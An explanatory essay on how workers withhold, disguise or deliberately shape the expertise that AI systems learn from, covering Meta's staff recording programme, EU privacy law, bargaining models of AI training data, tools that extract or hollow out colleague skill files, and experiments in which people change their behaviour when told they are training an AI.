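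The exemption for people who handle sensitive information is also in tension with Mark Zuckerberg's case for the programme. In leaked audio of a company meeting, he argued that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Meta has published no comparison of recordings from the two groups. But if he is right, exempting lawyers or personnel managers would remove some of the skilled judgment that was supposed to make staff recordings valuable.

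Leaving out Europe creates a similar gap. Training data from American laptops would contain American payroll rules, holiday requests and date formats, and reweighting it could not supply the German equivalents. Meta did confirm to its employees that the tool captured emails and chats that colleagues abroad exchanged with someone in the United States. The recording would contain a Dublin employee's finished message, but not the drafts, searches and revisions that produced it.

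If Meta revived the programme and made it voluntary, the mix of employees recorded would change again. Volunteers might have less reason to disguise what they do, but they might also have less sensitive jobs or worry less about AI than other employees. Recording everyone would avoid that bias only if employees complied, and when Meta tried it, some disabled the recorder.

### European limits on recording

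Europe is excluded from the tracking, which heise online says would face significant legal hurdles there. That is a safer description than Platformer's, which attributes the exclusion to privacy laws and worker protections that "prevent" such tracking. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not ban recording employees outright. It requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to disclose what it collects, with stricter conditions for information such as health records.

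The hardest condition for a programme like MCI to meet is purpose limitation. A company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that employees' chats exist for work communication and that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) notes that the GDPR also treats employees' consent as shaky because of the employer's power over them. Making the tool optional might therefore not be enough to bring it to Europe.

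Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that neither EU employee data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". That leaves open how the law treats data that a company collects without intending to. The commission had not opened a formal investigation by the start of June, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

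Workers in Europe can also ask what data an employer holds about them and, in many cases, demand its deletion. Meta told staff it would separate the recordings from identifying details, so that it could not look up or delete one person's data. This might protect people from their managers, but it also makes selection bias harder to correct. Unless the records include a substitute, such as a job title, an analyst can't tell whether a thousand hours of email came from fifty departments or one.

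RTÉ notes that France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for intrusive monitoring. It also argues that a tool like MCI would count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which covers workplace performance monitoring. Meta could reply that it doesn't use MCI to judge performance, and it is unclear how a regulator would classify a recorder whose only declared use is training AI.

American employers face no comparable federal restriction, although some states require them to tell staff about monitoring. The petition appeals instead to California's privacy laws, which give employees rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves.

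### Whether agents need the recordings

Little of this may matter, because computer-use agents can learn largely by trial and error. A developer gives an agent a simulated computer and a task, such as renaming a column in a spreadsheet, and lets it try many times. A program checks whether the column has the right name, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. No employee takes part, so employees can't affect the training by pausing a recording.

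Recent results strongly support this objection. *EvoCUA* (2026) used software to generate tasks together with programs to check the answers, and ran tens of thousands of practice attempts in parallel. The resulting agent completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The best of the OpenCUA models, which Wang and colleagues trained on human demonstrations, completed 45.0%. The two agents started from different underlying models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of practice. Still, a capable agent clearly doesn't require recordings on the scale of Meta's.

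Raw clicks alone are not very useful either. Wang and colleagues' model did poorly without written reasoning, which Meta would also have had to add to its logs.

Researchers still use human recordings, often near the start of training. *PC Agent-E* (2025) describes an agent built from just 312 human demonstrations. Its developers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose other actions that a person could have taken at each step, and the resulting agent outperformed Claude on a set of Windows tasks. Needing so few demonstrations weakens the case for recording a whole workforce. It also makes each recording matter more, because the proposed alternatives all start from screens that a person reached, so a kind of task missing from the 312 gets no alternatives. ByteDance relied heavily on trial and error for *UI-TARS-2* (2025), but it also used recordings of people who said aloud what they were thinking as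 they worked.

The stakes at Meta depend on which of its two purposes one takes seriously. If the aim was to teach models about dropdown menus, the objection largely succeeds, and losing three quarters of the sensitive tasks would do little damage. A menu in a payroll system works much like a menu anywhere else, and an agent can practise on it as often as needed.

Trial and error is harder to apply to Bosworth's agents, which would do most of the work, because it needs a way to tell success from failure. A program can check the name of a column, but it can't easily check whether a manager worded a warning fairly or asked the right colleague before sending it. Developers have more reason to look at how experienced people do that kind of work, which is also the work people are most likely to hide from a recorder.

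Recordings could also shape an agent that never imitates them, because a log of real work is an obvious guide to which tasks it should practise. In the invented case, a developer who set practice time in proportion to the recordings would give sensitive work 2.3% of that time instead of 10%. The agent would then be least practised at the tasks employees had kept out of the recordings.

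## Workers who withhold expertise from AI training

Meta's employees had many reasons to avoid its recorder, including exposed passwords and fear of layoffs, so their behaviour can't show how much AI training itself deterred them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tried to isolate this effect in an experiment reported in *Labor as Capital*. They told one group of American workers that records of their work can train AI, did not tell another, and asked both groups what they would share with their employers.

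### Two videos about AI at work

The September 2025 draft of the paper covers 1,039 full-time workers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each watched one of two animated videos, each about two minutes long. Both showed AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides, and said that AI might be able to do some of the viewer's work. Only one explained how AI learns these tasks, describing models that learn from recordings of the best customer-service workers or from the clicks of someone filing an expense report. It also told viewers that the data they produce every day could teach a model some of their skills.

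Both groups heard that AI might take over some of their tasks, so a general fear of automation can't explain a difference between them. But the training video also emphasized surveillance, and part of any difference may come from a dislike of being watched.

More than 80% of the workers said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer's documents did not contain. About 60% said their personal messages contained useful work information, and a similar share said the same of their personal AI prompts. After the video, the economists asked whether workers would record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring, and whether those with useful private messages or prompts would share them. They averaged the refusals into an index, which was 35% higher among workers who had seen the training video.

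That is a relative increase, and refusers were a minority in both groups. All five differences behind the index are in the same direction, but only one would be significant at the 5% level on its own.

Participants also said whether they would slow down, do worse work, or use monitored systems less if their employer were monitoring them. An index of these answers rose by 19%, but the change was not statistically significant. Most of the increase came from avoiding monitored systems, and almost none came from lower-quality work. If these answers reflect how people would behave, a company that announces AI training should worry more about selection, with employees moving work out of monitored systems, than about employees deliberately working badly while monitored.

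### Refusing ten dollars

Refusing a hypothetical request has no consequences, so the economists also asked about work that everyone in the study really did: answering surveys for money. Developers already build AI models that imitate survey respondents. In the 2025 draft, the economists asked for permission to use the day's answers to build one, without offering any payment. Most people agreed, and the training video reduced agreement by about 3%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The economists also asked how much people would charge to take a 100-minute survey to help build an AI model of their own preferences. Those who had seen the training video asked for $13 more on average, which was not statistically significant, and for only $4 more when reminded that the researchers might use somebody else's data instead.

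According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the March 2026 version covers 971 people and includes an offer of a $10 bonus for survey data they had already supplied. Among those who had seen the training video, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This is a sharper test because refusing saved no effort and cost them $10. With about 485 people in each group, the true gap probably lies between 10 and 22 percentage points.

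These results don't establish that attitudes hardened between the two versions. The newer video mentioned viewers' own survey responses, which may have made the issue feel more personal, and putting a price on the data may have made people wonder what it was worth. Still, this result is much better evidence than the 35% figure because it records what people did when refusing had a cost.

That evidence also concerns survey answers, which are very different from professional knowledge such as how to calm an angry client. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to professional knowledge in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work. Those in human resources, for example, handled an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from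 two simulated co-workers. A language model condensed all this into reusable instructions, which the participants could correct. The researchers then asked them to put the material in an organisation's repository, telling half that human professionals would use it and half that AI systems would.

Of the 31 people asked about sharing with humans, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about sharing with AI. One person in the AI group worried about having "trained AI to replace your functions". The answers were broadly similar when the researchers asked about a real repository, to which they said they would add whatever people released.

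Participants who agreed to share gave AI much the same kinds of material as they gave humans. If that holds more widely, withholding shrinks a dataset more by removing people entirely, as Meta's exemptions did, than by reducing what each remaining person contributes. But only eight people refused, so the size of the gap in refusals is very uncertain. People in a paid study may also feel more obliged to share than they would at work.

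### Wage bargaining when the firm can train an AI

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding as a way of protecting future pay. In their model, a firm and its workers bargain over wages in each of two periods. After agreeing on the first wage, each worker decides how much knowledge to put into the job. The firm records that knowledge and trains an AI on it. If wage talks fail in the second period, the firm can fall back on the AI. The firm can't write a contract for knowledge it doesn't know exists, and neither side can commit in advance to a second-period wage.

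The simplest case has one worker. Suppose that her full knowledge yields 10 in each period, that the two sides split any gains equally, and that an AI trained on a contribution of k can produce 0.6k by itself. In the second period, the firm compares the 10 she would produce with the 0.6k it could get without her, and the two sides split the difference:

Second-period wage = ½ × (10 − 0.6k)

| Case | Worker, period 1 | Firm, period 1 | Worker, period 2 | Firm, period 2 |
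|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI, worker unaware | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| AI, worker aware and able to hide knowledge at no cost | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A worker who doesn't know about the AI contributes all 10 and earns 5. In the second period, the firm has an AI that can produce 6, so only 4 is left to bargain over, and her wage falls to 2. The firm still employs her, because 10 is more than 6, so the AI produces nothing and total output is the same as it would be without AI. Her wage falls only because the firm would now lose less if she left.

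A worker who knows about the AI has a reason to withhold her expertise. She agrees on her first-period wage before deciding how much to contribute, so contributing more earns her nothing extra now and costs her up to 3 later. If hiding her expertise is free, she contributes nothing. The firm expects this and pays her nothing, so both earn 0 in the first period.

She ends up with 5 over the two periods. If she had shared everything at the old wage, like the unaware worker, she would have had 7. She would promise to hide nothing in return for higher pay now, and with equal bargaining power she could get 8 in the first period to make up for the 3 she loses in the second. Both sides would then end with 10, as they would without AI. But the firm can't check such a promise, because it doesn't know what she knows.

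The firm also loses when she withholds her expertise, getting 5 in total compared with 10 if AI did not exist. It could do better by committing not to train on her work, if she believed the commitment. A promise like Meta's, which covered only performance reviews, would not help.

The loss is this large only if hiding knowledge takes no effort and carries no risk. Each unit the worker hides raises her second-period wage by 0.3, so she would share everything if the effort or risk of hiding a unit outweighed that gain. A real employee who contributed nothing would also lose her job well before the second period. Cullen and colleagues use this assumption to show that everyone can end up worse off, not to predict that work will stop.

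It is unclear how easily people can hide what they know. CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), an abstract for a University of Toronto seminar on the paper, reports that workers believe they have a lot of flexibility, but they may have less than they think. In an OECD survey that the 2025 draft cites, 90% of the American firms that collected data on workers said those workers could not opt out.

The model also assumes that what a worker produces and what she reveals are the same quantity, so hiding knowledge always lowers output by the same amount. The phone-factory workers could partly separate the two by hiding their best methods only while managers were near, so secrecy reduced output far less than in the model's extreme case.

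### Holding back in a machine shop

Workers were holding back effort to protect future pay long before AI. The sociologist Donald Roy described this in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), based on his time as a drill operator in an American machine shop that paid by the piece in the 1940s. On jobs with a generous rate, the operators stopped at an informal ceiling even when they could have earned more, because they expected managers to cut the rate if people earned too much. On jobs with a poor rate, they dawdled, since hard work would barely lift them above their guaranteed hourly pay.

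Economists call the first kind of restraint the ratchet effect. If good results today raise the standard for tomorrow, people have a reason to produce worse results today. A manager can promise not to cut a piece rate, but workers have difficulty trusting him because he can change his mind once he has seen how fast the job can be done. The aware worker in the two-period model also holds back, and she has the same difficulty trusting a promise.

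Roy's managers still needed the operators after cutting a rate, and an operator who left took his skill with him, but an AI trained on his methods would stay. Output figures from Roy's shop would have misled a manager about how fast people could work. Workers who withhold expertise from an AI may instead distort the record of how they do the work, which is harder to check from totals.

Roy's fellow operators warned him not to exceed the ceiling, because one fast worker could get everyone's piece rate cut. Workers in the economists' model also have a stake in what their colleagues do. The more a worker's colleagues have taught the AI, the less she gains by hiding what she knows, because the firm can get most of it elsewhere. A few people who share freely can therefore undo the efforts of those who don't.

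### Selling data alone or together

An obvious remedy is to give each worker the right to sell her own data or refuse to. Cullen and colleagues described three policies to the people who had seen the training video: this one, a ban on using work data for AI, and a scheme in which coworkers would decide and sell together. Individual ownership had the most support, at about 70% according to the draft's text but 63.8% in its chart. Roughly 46% supported each of the other two.

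A single worker who owns her data has no reason to hide her expertise. If talks break down in the second period, the firm loses her data as well as her labour, so its AI is worth nothing and her wage goes back to 5.

Now suppose three workers know the same things, and the AI is as good as the best single contribution allows. Each worker may withdraw her own data, but the AI would still produce 6 without it because the other two have supplied the same knowledge. Each worker's wage is ½ × (10 − 6) = 2, which leaves all three in the same position as the unaware worker. None of them withholds, because withholding would not help. Individual ownership therefore gives the firm the knowledge it was missing but does not raise the workers' low pay.

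Under collective ownership, the three bargain as one. If talks fail, the firm loses all three workers and all of their data, so there is no AI to fall back on. The firm and the group split the whole output, and each worker gets 5. The advantage grows if the AI is better than the people who trained it. Suppose it can produce 12 in each job:

| Arrangement | Each worker's pay if the AI produces 6 | Each worker's pay if the AI produces 12 |
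|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Individual ownership | 5, then 2 | 5, then 0 |
| Collective ownership | 5, then 5 | 5, then 6 |

When an AI is this good, a worker bargaining alone has nothing left to offer, but workers as a group still control data the firm needs.

The workers' gain from bargaining as a group depends on the firm having no other source for its AI. If the firm could buy an outside AI that also produces 6 in each job, it would still have that fallback after all three workers withdrew their data, so even as a group they would get only 2 each. The group would be one seller among several, as each member was when bargaining alone. This is a realistic worry because general-purpose models keep improving and agents can learn many office tasks by trial and error. Collective ownership at a single company is most useful where the knowledge is particular to that company,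 such as how its oldest clients like to be treated.

The model also assumes that the group can agree. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that contributions from more and less skilled workers may differ greatly in value, which would make the proceeds hard to divide. They also acknowledge that workers may struggle to claim ownership of data they created with the employer's equipment and information.

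*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists several real agreements that can be compared with the theory. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. Both unions bargain with many studios at once, which makes it harder for a studio to get the same thing elsewhere. But neither agreement creates a pool of training data that members sell together. The actors' rules are closer to individual ownership on terms the union negotiated for everyone.

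Kim and Leavitt's *Data Rights for Workers* (2026) raises a similar doubt about individual rights on legal grounds. It argues that data protection law grew out of concern for consumers, and that extending it to workers would give them little protection because the law treats each person as an individual consumer of privacy.

The $10 offer raises a different problem for the theory. One survey-taker's answers are a tiny part of what a company needs to build an artificial respondent, and many other people will sell theirs. By the logic of the three workers, refusing therefore protects nobody's future pay, and someone who cared only about money should take the $10. Yet 41% of the people who had seen the training video refused, as did a quarter of those who hadn't. Some may have misjudged how much their own data mattered, but privacy, resentment or loyalty to other workers seems at least as likely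 an explanation. The experiment shows that telling people about AI training makes them hold back, but not that they do so for the reason in the theory. If the real reason is resentment, better bargaining rights might not persuade them to share what they know.

### Skill files and COLLEAGUE.SKILL

In China, the argument over who owns expertise has centred on skill files, which are written instructions that an AI agent follows to do a particular job and that anyone can read. Anthropic introduced the format for its Claude models in late 2025, and Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs later adopted it, according to The World of Chinese (2026). The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task calls for them. Using a skill requires no model training, so the agent loses the method if someone deletes the file.

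In 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released COLLEAGUE.SKILL, a program that writes such a file about a co-worker. Zhou told a Chinese news outlet that it took less than four hours to build, according to the South China Morning Post. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, Zhou describes it as a tool for when a colleague quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs". It received more than 6,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in five days. People began to joke about "refining" their colleagues (炼化同事), though the joke was uncomfortable for anyone whose employer might adopt the idea.

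*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works. The user gives it a name for the colleague and source material, which can include email archives, PDFs, screenshots and messages from workplace apps such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack. One set of prompts has a language model extract how the person works, including their procedures, standards and rules of thumb. Another has it extract how they deal with people, such as when they push back and how they phrase it. The program saves these as two documents and combines them in a third, so that an agent can use the colleague's methods with or without the personality.

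An engineer's file, for example, might include an instruction for an agent reviewing new code to check how the code authenticates users and handles sensitive data before anything less important. If the agent says or does something the engineer wouldn't, the user can type a correction such as "he would not say that". The program records the situation, the wrong behaviour and the right one, then produces a new version of the file and archives the old one.

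None of this requires the colleague to take part, and the messages already exist, so withholding has a limited effect. Corrections may come from someone other than the colleague, and over time the file could come to describe what the user thinks the colleague is like.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a file faithfully copies anyone, and they had not tested whether agents do better work with one. By late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars, and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. The developers warn that these figures show how widely people have shared the project, not whether it is useful.

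### How anti-distill hollows out a skill file

Three days after COLLEAGUE.SKILL was released, another developer, who writes as kokimemo, released a countermeasure called anti-distill. In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo claims that big technology companies now "universally" require their employees to contribute skills, turning hard-won experience into company property. This is a campaigner's claim and probably an exaggeration. The tool is meant for employees who have to hand in a skill file but would rather not share much of their expertise.

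Anti-distill is itself a skill, so the same kind of agent that would use the file can also sabotage it. According to Agent Skills Finder, it accepts either a folder made by COLLEAGUE.SKILL or an ordinary document. ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer* (2026) describes how the agent reads the file and replaces the valuable knowledge with filler that sounds professional. It then saves a cleaned version to submit and a private backup of what it removed. The user can choose to keep about 80%, 60% or 40% of the content.

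BestHub's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI* gives some examples, here in translation:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Redis keys must have an expiry time; send back any code that leaves it out | Caching follows team standards |
| Don't put HTTP calls inside a transaction | Take care that transaction boundaries are reasonable |
| When there is a problem, look for an outside cause first and never admit fault | Works out the full background before locating the cause |

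Redis is a program that stores data for quick access, and entries without an expiry time can pile up until they fill the memory. An agent with the original instruction would reject code that left out the expiry time. An agent with the replacement would have to find out the team's standards or rely on its general knowledge of programming.

How much damage this does depends on what the agent already knows. A good coding model is likely to know that cached data often needs an expiry time, so it might raise the issue anyway, though perhaps as a suggestion rather than a reason for rejection. But it won't know a rule that exists only because of an accident at this company three years ago. Filler should therefore do the most harm when it replaces the knowledge most specific to the company, which is also where a skill file had the most to add.

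That conclusion comes from reasoning, not measurement. *SkillsBench*, which Li, Liu and colleagues released in 2026 to measure how well agent skills work across different tasks, suggests a way to test it. Researchers could give an agent the same tasks with the original file, with the hollowed-out file and with no file. If the hollowed-out file did no better than no file, anti-distill would have removed everything useful. The hollowed-out file could even do worse if its vague instructions distracted the agent or made it overconfident.

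The third line of the table differs because a company would probably prefer an agent that works out the background to one that never admits fault. The replacement distorts how the employee really behaves, but it may be closer to what the company needs.

Hollowing out a file is harder to spot than pausing a recorder, because the document still looks complete, with all its headings in place. A suspicious manager could test the file on old problems with known answers, but a poor result would not prove that the employee had withheld anything, since many employees write vague documents anyway. The private backup would prove it, because it is a full record of what the employee withheld, but the employee holds it and has the least reason to show it. Neither the phone factory nor Meta could have produced such a record.

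### What anti-distill can't protect

A company can use sources other than the file an employee submits. Guidance quoted by BestHub ranks the sources for a skill by quality, with long documents that people wrote themselves first, then messages in which they made decisions, then casual chat. Anti-distill can spoil the documents, but it does nothing to the messages or chat. An engineer who rejected code because it lacked an expiry time has probably left a comment explaining why.

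Her teammates also know the rule, which raises the problem of the three interchangeable workers again. If one of them submits an honest file, the company has the rule and everyone else has hidden it for nothing. Anti-distill lets each employee withhold knowledge alone, but for knowledge that a team shares, it would work only if the whole team used it. It better protects what one person knows and has never written down, which is also the hardest knowledge to get into a skill file.

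Little is known about how many people use Anti-distill at work. It had more than 800 stars by the time of BestHub's report, but a star can mean approval, curiosity or amusement, and nobody has published a count of the hollowed-out files that employees have submitted. The idea has spread to COLLEAGUE.SKILL's own gallery, which includes colleague-skill's *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, a template for undergraduates who are about to leave a research group and suspect that their supervisor wants to distil them. It is hard to tell how much of this is protest, joke or practical tool. No AI system is known to have learned from a hollowed-out file.

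Employees can also withhold expertise fairly easily when handing in a document, because they know what the company is asking for. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what people teach an AI assistant while using it. In the paper's example, a customer-service worker replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for someone in financial hardship. The company logs both replies and saves the worker's version as an example for the assistant to look up later. It can also use the pair as preference data.

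Someone can find and delete the correction while it is still a piece of text. After the company has trained a model on it and thousands of others, there is no reliable way to remove one worker's contribution. The worker could avoid this by not making the correction, but then the customer would get the wrong answer. She could also stop using the assistant, though Ekelhart and colleagues point out that this may mean giving up the tool through which her employer organises the work.

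## People who know they are teaching an AI

A customer-service worker who knows that her company trains its assistant on her corrections may write them both to help the current customer and to show the assistant how to reply next time. People who fear for their jobs may withhold what they know, but people who care how an AI will behave can use the record to teach it. This also changes their behaviour, but it may improve the data. The clearest evidence comes from a bargaining game played for cents and from a music player, neither of which involved an employer.

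### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people choose differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. In the first experiment, 213 online participants each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The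 researchers did not mention training to the other 103.

The stakes were tiny. Participants received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every offer of $3 or less would lose about 5 cents on average. Basic pay for the six-minute task was about 85 cents.

People who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other group did, but responded to higher offers in much the same way. The paper shows the rejection rates only in a chart. Its test results imply a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation, so a random member of the training group would be stricter about low offers than a random member of the other group roughly 60% of the time.

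That could have been self-interested, because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment added a group of 107 people who were training an AI that only others would face. Another 127 expected to face the AI they trained, and 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the third group, this time by between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, and were less willing to accept $4. The two training groups did not differ detectably, although they were too small to rule out a modest difference.

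Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair to others as well as to themselves. However, TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes another version of the experiment in which nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, and the results were much the same. Their conclusion does not easily explain this, since a fair AI would have helped no one in the study. Perhaps the mention of training makes people feel that they are setting an example, whoever follows it.

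People may also have changed their behaviour because they felt watched. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* (2024), the researchers later removed the webcam icon, and people still gave up money. The researchers also recorded everyone's choices, so being recorded can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. This makes the comparison cleaner than that of the two videos about AI at work, where the video about training also emphasised surveillance.

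### What an AI could learn from the rejections

The researchers did not tell participants how the AI would learn, and the 2023 paper does not report training one on their choices. The effect of the extra rejections would depend on what the AI was for. Suppose a developer builds an AI proposer that picks whichever offer earns it the most on average. If it offers x dollars out of 10, its average take is (10 − x) × P(accept x). With invented acceptance rates, this gives:

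| Offer | Accepted by people not training an AI | Proposer's average take | Accepted by people training an AI | Proposer's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 80% | $5.60 | 60% | $4.20 |
| $4 | 92% | $5.52 | 90% | $5.40 |

An AI that learned from the first group would offer $3, and one that learned from the second would offer $4, so the second group would get the fair AI they seem to have wanted. If that AI later bargained with people like those in the first group, most of them would get a dollar more than they would have settled for, and the AI would earn only 8 cents less per round.

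An AI that imitates the responders would instead learn from the same rejections to turn money down. If it then bargained on behalf of someone who would rather have $3 than nothing, that person would lose the $3 because of the teachers' sense of fairness.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, studied this second kind of AI. In three experiments, they told some participants that their choices would train an AI responder, which would answer proposals in a later session, either from them or from other participants. A participant who expects to make proposals to the AI herself might be offered $2. If she accepts, she would get the $2 and help train an AI that will accept $2 from her, leaving her with $8. If she rejects the offer, she would give up the $2 and probably earn less in the later session too.

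Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer from this that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections are good evidence against the idea that people calculate how to profit from the training, but weaker evidence about how fast or carefully they think, because someone can deliberate at length and still refuse on principle. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool suggested a simpler explanation for the earlier experiments, saying that participants might not have considered the future consequences at all and "could just be taking the easy way out".

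### Behaviour after the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The researchers invited participants to play again, this time telling them that their choices would not train an AI. According to GovTech, people came back two or three days later. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour, although that session had lasted only about five minutes.

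Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, though five minutes is a short time in which to form one. People may instead have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have led them to settle on the lowest offer they would accept. A gap of a few days is also too short to show whether the change would last for months. The change still fits the definition of lasting change, since it continued after the reason for it had gone.

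This makes the effect of a recorder harder to measure. Suppose a company switches its recorder off for a week to see whether people work differently. If the altered behaviour persists, that week will look the same as the one before, and the company will wrongly conclude that the recorder had no effect. It needs a comparison group that never heard about the training, like the one in these experiments, but no such group exists if the company told everyone. Older records are the next best comparison, though other events can change behaviour in the meantime, as the layoffs at Meta may have done.

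### Steering a music recommender

Many people have years of practice teaching an algorithm, because streaming services and social media use their past behaviour to decide what to show them next. Treiman got the idea for her experiments from her habit of swiping quickly past videos to stop an app from showing her more of the same.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this strategization. They contrast naive users with strategic ones, using U(Bₜ, Zₜ) for the enjoyment a user gets from responding to item Zₜ with behaviour Bₜ. A naive user picks the Bₜ that maximises U(Bₜ, Zₜ) for the current item, whereas a strategic user maximises the expected total of U over all T items, taking into account that each response affects later items.

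Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of cats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching the video is worth 3 to her and skipping it is worth 0. If she watches it, her next four videos will be cat videos worth 1 each, for a total of 7. If she skips it, she will get four varied videos worth 2 each, for a total of 8. So she skips a video she would have enjoyed, and the log records a lack of interest.

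On a real service, it is hard to separate listeners' attempts to shape their recommendations from their ordinary taste, because the recommendations change along with their behaviour. Cen and colleagues therefore built their own music player and had it choose songs at random, whatever the listener did. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like.

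Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service like Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest received no such information.

People who heard that ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. People who had no information fell in between, differing from each of the other groups by about three ratings.

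The promise of personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more ratings, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to sort through more music. The promise led to 4.7 extra ratings among people who used a music service more than once a week, but only 1.5 among those who used one less often. Frequent users may have had more practice, or cared more about good recommendations.

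One objection is that people who are told that likes matter will press the like button to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings, although their instructions never mentioned ratings. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because people concentrating on how long they listen may forget about the buttons. The effect of promising recommendations is harder to explain as a wish to please the researchers, because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, and neither version suggested pressing anything more often.

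One participant said they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar ones. Another said they avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, so that similar artists would not fill their feed. Cen and colleagues report that about 47% of participants described behaving like this on real services. The figure is uncertain, partly because the survey question suggested examples of the behaviour. Cen and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

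Developers can easily misread data like this. If likes go up when a service tests a new algorithm, people may like the new recommendations less and be pressing the button more often to correct them, but developers would usually conclude that people prefer them. The same could happen with an office assistant whose developers count how often employees accept or rate its suggestions.

### Showing and doing

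A thumbs-up for a song someone hates misreports their taste in that song, but it may be a helpful instruction to play more of the genre. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues studied this difference in demonstrations. (Mark Ho is a different researcher from Chien-Ju Ho, who worked with Treiman.) In one task, people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, only some of which were safe to step on. People who were only doing the task tended to head straight for the goal. Those showing someone else how to do it tended to choose routes that made clear which colours were safe, even if these took longer.

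Mark Ho and colleagues then gave both kinds of demonstration to inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer a person's goals from their actions. Standard algorithms learned better from showing than from doing, although nobody had designed them to recognise teaching. A change that makes recorded behaviour less like what people usually do can therefore make it better training data.

Similarly, if the employee with the expense claim knew that an agent was learning from her, she might open the list of cost codes and point to the right one instead of typing it from memory. That would be slower, but the recording would then contain information the agent needs.

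When people add steps to a demonstration to make it clearer, a model may mistakenly learn those steps as part of the task. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse worker is teaching a robot to fetch boxes from one of two shelves at the far end of an open floor. She normally walks 20 metres up the middle, a route that leads to either shelf, so an onlooker can't tell which one she wants until the last few steps. When the robot is watching, she walks 26 metres along the left wall instead, to make it obvious from the start that she is going to the left-hand shelf.

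The robot's software has to work out whether she prefers the wall for its own sake. Say it begins by giving this a probability of 10%. Suppose also that it assumes literal behaviour, meaning that she is just doing her job. It expects a worker who prefers the wall to use it on 80% of trips, and a worker with no such preference to use it on 10%. After one trip along the wall, the probability that she prefers it is

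(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

After three trips it is 98%. The robot correctly learns which shelf to go to, but from then on it travels six unnecessary metres every time.

Software built on the assumption that the worker is teaching would predict that she often takes the route along the wall, say on 70% of trips, even if she has no preference, because that route makes her goal clear. Three trips along the wall would then raise the estimated probability that she prefers it only from 10% to 14%, and the robot would take the shorter route through the middle. If she was not teaching and avoids the middle because forklifts cross it, the software would send the robot into the forklifts' path.

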